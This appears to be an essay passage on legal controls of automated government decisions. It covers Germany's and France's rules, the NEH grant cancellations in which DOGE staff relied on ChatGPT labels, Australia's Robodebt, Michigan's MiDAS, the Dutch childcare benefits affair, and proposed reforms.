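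Germany limits automation by type of decision. Since 2017, section 35a of its federal Administrative Procedure Act has allowed a fully automated administrative act only if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion or room for judgment. This can include setting a vehicle tax based on engine size and emissions, but not deciding whether a foreigner's business plan serves the regional economy.

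Tax and social security have their own, somewhat looser rules. German tax offices can issue assessments automatically, but if a taxpayer writes an explanation in the field provided, an official has to look at the case. This safeguard takes little effort and is sensible, because the taxpayer often knows better than the office when her case is unusual.

The German rule leaves difficult judgments to people without requiring anyone to examine the software. However, it applies only to fully automated acts. If an official approves each result with a click, section 35a no longer forbids the system. Whether a person actually judges the case then depends on whether the approval is genuine, and experiments on reviewers give good reason to doubt that it is.

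France allows public bodies to automate even decisions that involve discretion. In June 2018 its Constitutional Council upheld a law that let them base individual decisions entirely on an algorithm, but attached conditions. The body must be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and in a form they can understand, how the algorithm worked in their case. It therefore can't rely solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the body controlling and validating the changes.

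This is narrower than a ban on machine learning, though people often describe it as one. A model that a public body trains, tests and then freezes does not revise its own rules in use. Such a model could still fail the explanation condition, and a large language model probably would, because nobody can yet explain in detail how it reached a particular answer.

Suppose a law provides that an agency "may" pay a grant to families in hardship, and a trained model refuses a family's application. In Australia, under a deeming provision, the refusal would count as the official's decision, and the family could challenge it as such. In Germany, the word "may" would normally give the official discretion, so the model could not refuse the grant on its own. A French agency could use a model it had validated if it could explain the refusal. A British department without a statute like the one for welfare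 benefits would have to argue that the Carltona principle covers software. The United States has no general statute on this, so an American court would look at the law that created the agency, as one court did in 2026.

### How 1,400 grants were lost

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds research, archives, museums and public education. Congress gave the NEH's chairperson the power to award grants, but the chairperson must normally wait for a recommendation from a council that includes 26 private citizens. In April 2025, more than 1,400 grant recipients received letters in the acting chairman's name cancelling their grants, which were worth over $100 million in total. Federal judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, issued on 7 May 2026, ruled that the acting chairman had not made the decision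 to cancel them.

The cancellations began with executive orders that President Trump issued in early 2025 against "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI) and several other causes. Agency staff went through grants awarded since January 2021, when President Biden took office, and rated each one's connection to these causes as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March, the agency's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office Trump had created within the Executive Office of the President. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had experience in government or in administering grants.

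Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and had listed some of the results as "Craziest Grants". He then gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant that staff had rated "not applicable" and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and be under 120 characters. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the organisations that sued, counts 1,162 descriptions he submitted this way. Fox didn't define DEI for ChatGPT and admitted that he was unsure how it interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

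ChatGPT labelled a project to digitise recordings of Boston Pops concerts as DEI, with the explanation that sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes DEI. It gave the same label to the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but not to a reading programme for veterans and others in West Texas. According to McMahon, the government could not identify any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation.

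Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, received a spreadsheet with these explanations but did not know that ChatGPT had written them. On 31 March Fox told him there was "pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that there had been no pressure from the White House and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up. On 1 April McDonald asked Fox to spare the grants whose explanations showed no connection to DEI, but added that "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

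DOGE staff drafted the letters, and Fox sent them from email addresses outside the agency. Someone at DOGE typed "/s/ Michael McDonald" at the bottom. One version told recipients that their grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms, although nobody had checked for violations. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, many for archives such as the papers of George Washington.

### Twenty-seven documents

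An American court normally reviews an agency's decision using the administrative record, the documents that the agency considered when deciding. The government first produced 27 documents, which did not show who had chosen the grants or by what criteria and did not mention ChatGPT. In December 2025 McMahon held that the record was incomplete and ordered the government to complete it. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. In January 2026 the claimants' lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and another senior NEH official, Adam Wolfson, under oath.

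The new evidence changed the result on one of the main claims, that DOGE had acted without authority. When McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellations in 2025, she thought the claimants had not yet shown that they were likely to prove this claim. In 2026 she thought the evidence allowed no other conclusion than that DOGE had lacked authority.

Some evidence was permanently lost. McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had all used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. McMahon criticised this but refused to penalise the government, because the claimants had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone got rid of them to keep them out of the lawsuit.

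The claimants were fortunate in the evidence that survived. McDonald had conceded in an email that the decision was not his, and Fox had kept ChatGPT's answers in a spreadsheet. If McDonald had telephoned instead and Fox had saved only a list of grants, the claimants might have had only 1,400 letters that appeared to come from the right official. They also had three national scholarly associations and the Authors Guild on their side, while a single recipient who had lost $60,000 could hardly have paid for the same investigation.

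### What the court decided

McMahon reached three main conclusions. First, the cancellations were ultra vires, because Congress had given DOGE no power over NEH grants. The executive orders gave DOGE only an advisory role, and the president could not have used them to give it the chairperson's powers. McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider", but he couldn't explain why some grants had survived and others had not, and McMahon called his name on the letters "a fig leaf".

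She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by cancelling grants because it associated them with DEI or with the Biden administration. Many of the labels were absurd, but this made no difference because the government had acted on them. Finally, she held that the government had violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by using race, ethnicity, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to cancel.

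The government had argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon compared this argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it". DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. She held that AI-generated classifications are the government's own "for constitutional purposes" when it adopts them in its official actions.

This rule is sound, and it is especially effective when the AI puts its reasons in writing. ChatGPT had explained that one documentary counted as DEI because it explored an event that affected "Black civil rights". By adopting that explanation, the government classified the grant by race, and courts review racial classifications very strictly whatever the motive. If the model had given the documentary only a score of 66, there would have been no such explanation to adopt, and the claimants would have had to prove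 a discriminatory purpose in some other way. They could have done so here, because Fox had searched for words like "tribal" and testified that he agreed with ChatGPT about the documentary. It would have been much harder to prove if he had kept quiet.

McMahon declared the cancellations void, ordered the government to withdraw the letters and prohibited it from cancelling the grants again on similar grounds. She did not order it to pay anyone. The outcome may still change. According to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the federal appeals court in New York is considering whether the cancellations violated equal protection.

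### If the chairman had used ChatGPT himself

Fox and Cavanaugh took over McDonald's decision. ChatGPT helped them choose grants, but they would have lacked authority even if they had read every application. The case therefore leaves open what happens when an official who has the authority to decide adopts an AI system's output wholesale.

The free speech and equal protection claims depended on the criteria for cancelling grants, so they would probably have succeeded even if McDonald had typed the prompt himself, copied the answers into his own spreadsheet and signed every letter without reading the applications. The claim about authority would have been weaker in that case. McMahon's reasoning suggests that even a chairperson may not cancel grants in bulk for reasons that Congress never adopted, but that objection would apply whether or not he used ChatGPT.

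Now suppose his reason is lawful. He asks a model which recipients have broken the terms of their grants, and cancels the 300 it names. He is the right official, so the only remaining objection about authority is that he never made up his own mind. *Morgan* supports that objection in principle, but it concerned a law that required a full hearing, and grant recipients may not be entitled to one. The rule against rubber-stamping concerns outside bodies, and a court might see the model as an office tool.

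The presumption that officials do their duty would also protect the chairman. McMahon examined whether McDonald had really made the decisions he signed because the first record was obviously incomplete and later documents contradicted McDonald. A chairman who filed the prompt, the model's answers and a signed list would have a much tidier record, even if he had spent no time on any of the 300 grants. The recipients might do better to show that the model was wrong about them than to argue that the chairman had not really decided.

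## Public bodies: reasons, court review and repayment

If a chairman cancels 300 grants because a model selected them, the recipients will struggle to show that the model was wrong unless they know why it selected their grants. As a second control on its decisions, a public body must have a lawful reason for what it does, and it often has to state that reason and show a court the evidence behind it. Companies have far fewer such duties, apart from those such as the European right to an explanation of automated decisions.

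### What counts as an adequate reason

The main American test comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), which requires an agency to examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". A federal agency had required carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seatbelts, then withdrew the requirement because most carmakers planned to fit belts that people could detach. The Supreme Court held the withdrawal unlawful because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone.

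The reason also has to be genuine. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the commerce secretary wanted to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights. Documents showed he had wanted the question long before, and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Supreme Court thought the evidence could have supported the question, but sent the decision back because the stated reason "seems to have been contrived".

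American courts check an agency's stated reason for a decision against the whole administrative record, including documents that hurt the agency's case. They don't let the agency's lawyers substitute a better reason later.

English law has no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes impose one, and fairness often requires reasons when a lot is at stake. The reasons must be clear enough for the person affected to understand why she lost on the main points in dispute. The EU treaties require EU institutions to state reasons, and national authorities generally have to do so when they apply EU law.

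### When the reason is a model's output

Suppose a benefits agency refuses a woman's disability claim because a model estimates an 82% chance that she can work. Whether that estimate supports the refusal depends on how the developers defined "can work" and how often the model is right about people with her condition. If the agency can justify the definition and the model's accuracy, an American court might well accept its explanation, since courts usually defer to agencies on technical predictions. But that explanation justifies using the model in general. It doesn't show the woman which facts counted against her, so she can't point out any that are wrong.

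If the agency asks a language model to write her a fuller explanation after she sues, an American court will normally ignore it, for the same reason it ignores new arguments from the agency's lawyers. English courts let officials clarify their reasons later but are reluctant to let them substitute new ones.

The case is harder when a model recommends a refusal and writes the explanation for it, and an official signs both. If she has read the file and agrees, the explanation becomes her own reason, much as it would if an assistant had drafted it, whether or not it describes what happened inside the model. If she hasn't read the file, the explanation may have little to do with why the model recommended refusal, because models' explanations often leave out what influenced their output.

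In the census case, the secretary's staff knew where the idea had come from. An official who sincerely believes a model's explanation has contrived nothing, so the case doesn't quite cover her. Courts should extend the rule to her anyway, because a false reason misleads the claimant just as much when nobody lied. The agency can also easily test the explanation by rerunning the model without the fact that the letter cites, as an expert could with the job applicant's employment gap.

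### Robodebt

The worst failures so far involved much simpler software. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, took people's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period the records covered, and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight while on benefits. The recipient had to explain any difference, and if she didn't, the government decided that she owed it money.

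Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and spends the other half on benefits with no other income. Under simplified rules, her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. Averaging her earnings over the year gives A$500 a fortnight, so the government appears to have overpaid her by A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits, and it demands A$2,600 that she does not owe.

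According to Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Lawyers at the social services department had warned in 2014 that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income. The 2015 cabinet proposal did not mention income averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

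A tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging, but its first-level decisions were private and bound only the parties. Because the department did not appeal, it could lose one case and keep using the method against everyone else. It stopped only in November 2019, when claimants were bringing the issue to the Federal Court.

In 2021 the court approved a class settlement of about A$112 million, on top of the government's promise to refund the money it had taken. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to demand evidence, then published thousands of documents, including many the claimants had never seen. In its July 2023 report, the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

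The new documents let the claimants allege misfeasance in public office. This claim requires proof that an official knew an act was unlawful and likely to cause harm, or was recklessly indifferent to both. The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation, and Beach approved the deal in June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered, according to The New Daily (2026). It puts the scheme's total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. People who had repaid money can take A$1,750 without proving loss, or claim more with evidence. The last payments should arrive by the end of July 2028, nearly nine years after the scheme ended.

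Both settlements covered the same government conduct, but the second provided more than four times as much compensation. Claimants who settle before seeing the internal documents may therefore accept far too little.

Few individuals have answered for the scheme. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. A 2024 report by the NACC's Inspector focused on the commissioner's conduct after he declared a conflict of interest over one of the six. The NACC then investigated without him and found serious corrupt conduct by two officials (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). Mark Withnell had intentionally misled another department while it was preparing the cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about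 government.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission referred neither official to prosecutors, because their key admissions are not admissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the commission blamed federal departments for his failure to realise that their advice was misleading. The findings against both officials concerned lies they told other people and did not depend on how the software worked.

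### Michigan's fraud detector

Michigan's unemployment agency spent $47 million on a system called MiDAS, which began deciding fraud cases by itself in October 2013. It looked for discrepancies between what workers and employers had reported. Like Robodebt, it could spread earnings evenly, in this case over the weeks of a quarter. It sent a questionnaire, often through an online account the worker no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as fraud. The state could then demand the benefits back with a penalty of four times the amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

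Michigan acknowledged that 93% of about 22,000 fraud findings made without human review were wrong, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. When the agency checked a further group of cases in which staff had played some part, it found errors in about 44%. Human involvement therefore seems to have reduced errors, but the agency still wrongly accused many people.

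Workers sued agency officials and the companies that had supplied parts of the system. In 2019, at an early stage of the case, a federal appeals court refused to give several officials immunity, because people clearly have a right to notice and a hearing before the state takes their property. But the case had ended by 2023 without any official or supplier being found liable.

In a separate suit against the state, the Michigan Supreme Court held in 2022 that the workers could claim damages for a breach of their constitutional rights. The state settled for $20 million that October (Michigan Public, 2022), and a judge approved the settlement in January 2024. It covered about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*), although the state has acknowledged that MiDAS accused about 40,000.

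### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit for risk of error, and one of the factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff then examined the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model gave these staff no information about why it had selected a file.

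The authority used the score to choose whom to examine, but a legal rule caused most of the harm. A parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the nursery's fees often had to return the whole year's benefit. Someone who had received €15,000 and could not account for €200 might have to repay all €15,000. Going to court didn't help these parents for years, because the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, thought the legislation left no choice and upheld this approach. It reversed its position in October 2019.

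The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry described an "unprecedented injustice", but Mark Rutte returned as prime minister after the next election. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality data, which only moved money from one part of the state to another. The state has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and pays each at least €30,000. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation, partly because the tax authority, as part of the state, is immune from prosecution.

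### What changes with current AI

Robodebt and MiDAS mostly applied fixed rules, and the Dutch model was far simpler than today's language models. Newer systems could avoid some of these mistakes. For example, a language model can read a year of payslips and work out what someone earned each fortnight, so an agency wouldn't need to average their income.

But Robodebt's simplicity also made it easier to defeat. Once lawyers knew that the debts relied on averaging, they could compare one formula with the legislation, and the same argument covered 433,000 people. A language model might misread a payslip in one case and invent a second job in another. Each claimant would have to show what went wrong in her own case, and a court might doubt that thousands of different errors belong in one class action. Robodebt's letters were also crude enough to make people suspicious. A model can give every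 wrong decision a polite and specific explanation, which may make people less likely to appeal.

### Why people don't get their money back

Governments have protections that companies don't. American states can often refuse to be sued for damages, and the Michigan workers succeeded only because their state's supreme court allowed an exception for constitutional rights. American officials aren't personally liable unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. This protects officials from liability for breaking a rule they didn't expect, but it also means that the first people harmed by a new technology are the least likely to win.

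Time limits can exclude even people with good claims. MiDAS made its accusations between October 2013 and August 2015, but the settlement covered only people whose assets the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Michigan law gave the workers six months from the seizure to give notice of a claim, and they had sued in September 2015. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that the judge called the deal a "100 percent settlement or better" for those the lawyers could represent.

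Suppliers' trade secrets are another obstacle. Houston's school district rated teachers with software from the company SAS that estimated how much each had improved pupils' test scores. The district could dismiss teachers with low ratings, but SAS kept its method secret and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their ratings for mistakes. He suggested that the remedy might be to stop the district from using secret scores to dismiss people, rather than to make SAS publish its method. The district later settled on roughly those terms.

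This is a good solution because it lets the supplier keep its secret but makes the public body choose between secrecy and using the software for serious decisions. The English Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in a 2020 case about police use of facial recognition in South Wales. It accepted that a supplier might have commercial reasons for secrecy, but held that the police still had their own duty to find out whether the software was biased.

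None of this helps someone who never learns that software was involved. Australia's information regulator checked the websites of 23 federal agencies with authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's privacy law must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025). That should help journalists and campaigners, but a sentence in the refusal letter saying that software was involved would be more useful to people who lose a benefit, since few of them will read a privacy policy.

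### Rules that apply before the harm

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to assess a system before they use it. A questionnaire places the system on one of four levels according to how much harm it could do, and a human must make the final decision at the top two levels. Departments must tell people that they use automation and explain the results. They must also keep the right to examine and test software they buy, a requirement that would have prevented much of the trouble in Houston.

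The directive's weakness is that each department decides whether it applies. Canadian immigration officers use a tool called Chinook, which displays applications in a spreadsheet and offers standard wording for refusals. The immigration department doesn't treat Chinook as an automated decision system because, it says, the tool neither makes nor recommends decisions.

In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant who was refused a work permit complained about the department's Chinook software. The Federal Court found that an officer had made the decision, and that the decision was reasonable whether or not software had helped. That is right if the officer really considered the application. But applicants have little way to show that an officer didn't, because the department has told the court in another case that it deletes Chinook's working spreadsheets every day. Courts need a record to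 review a decision, so the duty to keep those files matters more than whether the department calls the tool AI.

American federal agencies work under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies had a year to test these systems, assess their impact, train the staff who oversee them and offer a route to human review, or stop using them. Their chief AI officers can waive the requirements. The memorandum also dropped a requirement in its 2024 predecessor to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them, which makes the route to human review much less useful. People cannot sue an agency for breaking the memorandum itself.

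Australia has the most recent reason to act, but it has moved slowly. The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in July 2023. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) describes a consultation that ended in January 2025. In July 2026 the government gave the attorney-general the job of developing the framework. The law academic Henry Fraser pointed out that this was a "renewed commitment" to something the commission had recommended three years earlier.

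Independent MP Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), introduced in September, would require agencies to disclose automated decisions, let humans override high-risk ones and offer a fast review. It would also stop agencies from automating most discretionary judgments, according to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). However, bills without government support rarely pass.

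Australian agencies have continued to automate decisions. In November 2025 the government made an assessment tool compulsory in aged care. Human assessors collect the information, and the tool sets the level of funding. At first, assessors could not override it, even for people whose health had worsened. According to iTnews, a Senate inquiry heard that 834 people had asked for an internal review. The government has since allowed corrections, but Kate Chaney MP says they cover only "clearly incorrect" results.

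A disability insurance bill went further, proposing to let computers make "evaluative determinations", including exercising discretion. Parliament had passed the new disability law by late August 2026, according to the NDIS website. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for officials who prepare legislation, says that a system making decisions under a statute needs express authority. It also warns of "unclear reasons for decisions", a problem that granting authority can't fix.

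### Can existing law cope?

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr of the University of Pennsylvania think that American law needs little change. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), they argue that an agency that uses machine learning hasn't given up its power as long as officials choose the objective and stay in control. They also see no barrier in principle from due process, because courts decide what procedure is due by weighing the person's interest, the risk of error, and the value and cost of extra safeguards, and an accurate model does well on that test. Their *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019) adds that an agency can give adequate reasons by explaining what the model is for, what data it uses and how well it performs in tests. Courts already accept the results of complicated instruments on similar terms, and human officials' reasoning can't be observed directly either.

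Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron argue in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that legislatures give agencies power, and courts defer to them, because agencies have expertise and use judgment, so an agency that buys software it doesn't understand has a weaker claim to both power and deference. Their argument is persuasive for Michigan, where the agency let MiDAS decide fraud cases without finding out that it was usually wrong. It is weaker for an agency that carefully builds and tests its own model, because that work may take more expertise than training clerks.

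A stronger reply is that evidence about the whole system can't settle a complaint about one case. Suppose staff decide 100,000 claims a year and get 90% right, and a model would get 95% right. Claimants as a group would be better off with the model, and Coglianese and Lehr are right that a court should let the agency use it. But 5,000 people a year would still get the wrong decision, and the test report that justifies the system doesn't distinguish them from the other 95,000.

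Under Coglianese and Lehr's approach, courts can still consider those 5,000, because they must also weigh the value of extra safeguards. A new review by someone who reads the file and can overrule the model is most valuable when the agency can't explain the original result. If 10,000 people a year asked for a review and each one cost $200, the agency would spend $2 million a year, or $20 for every claim it decided.
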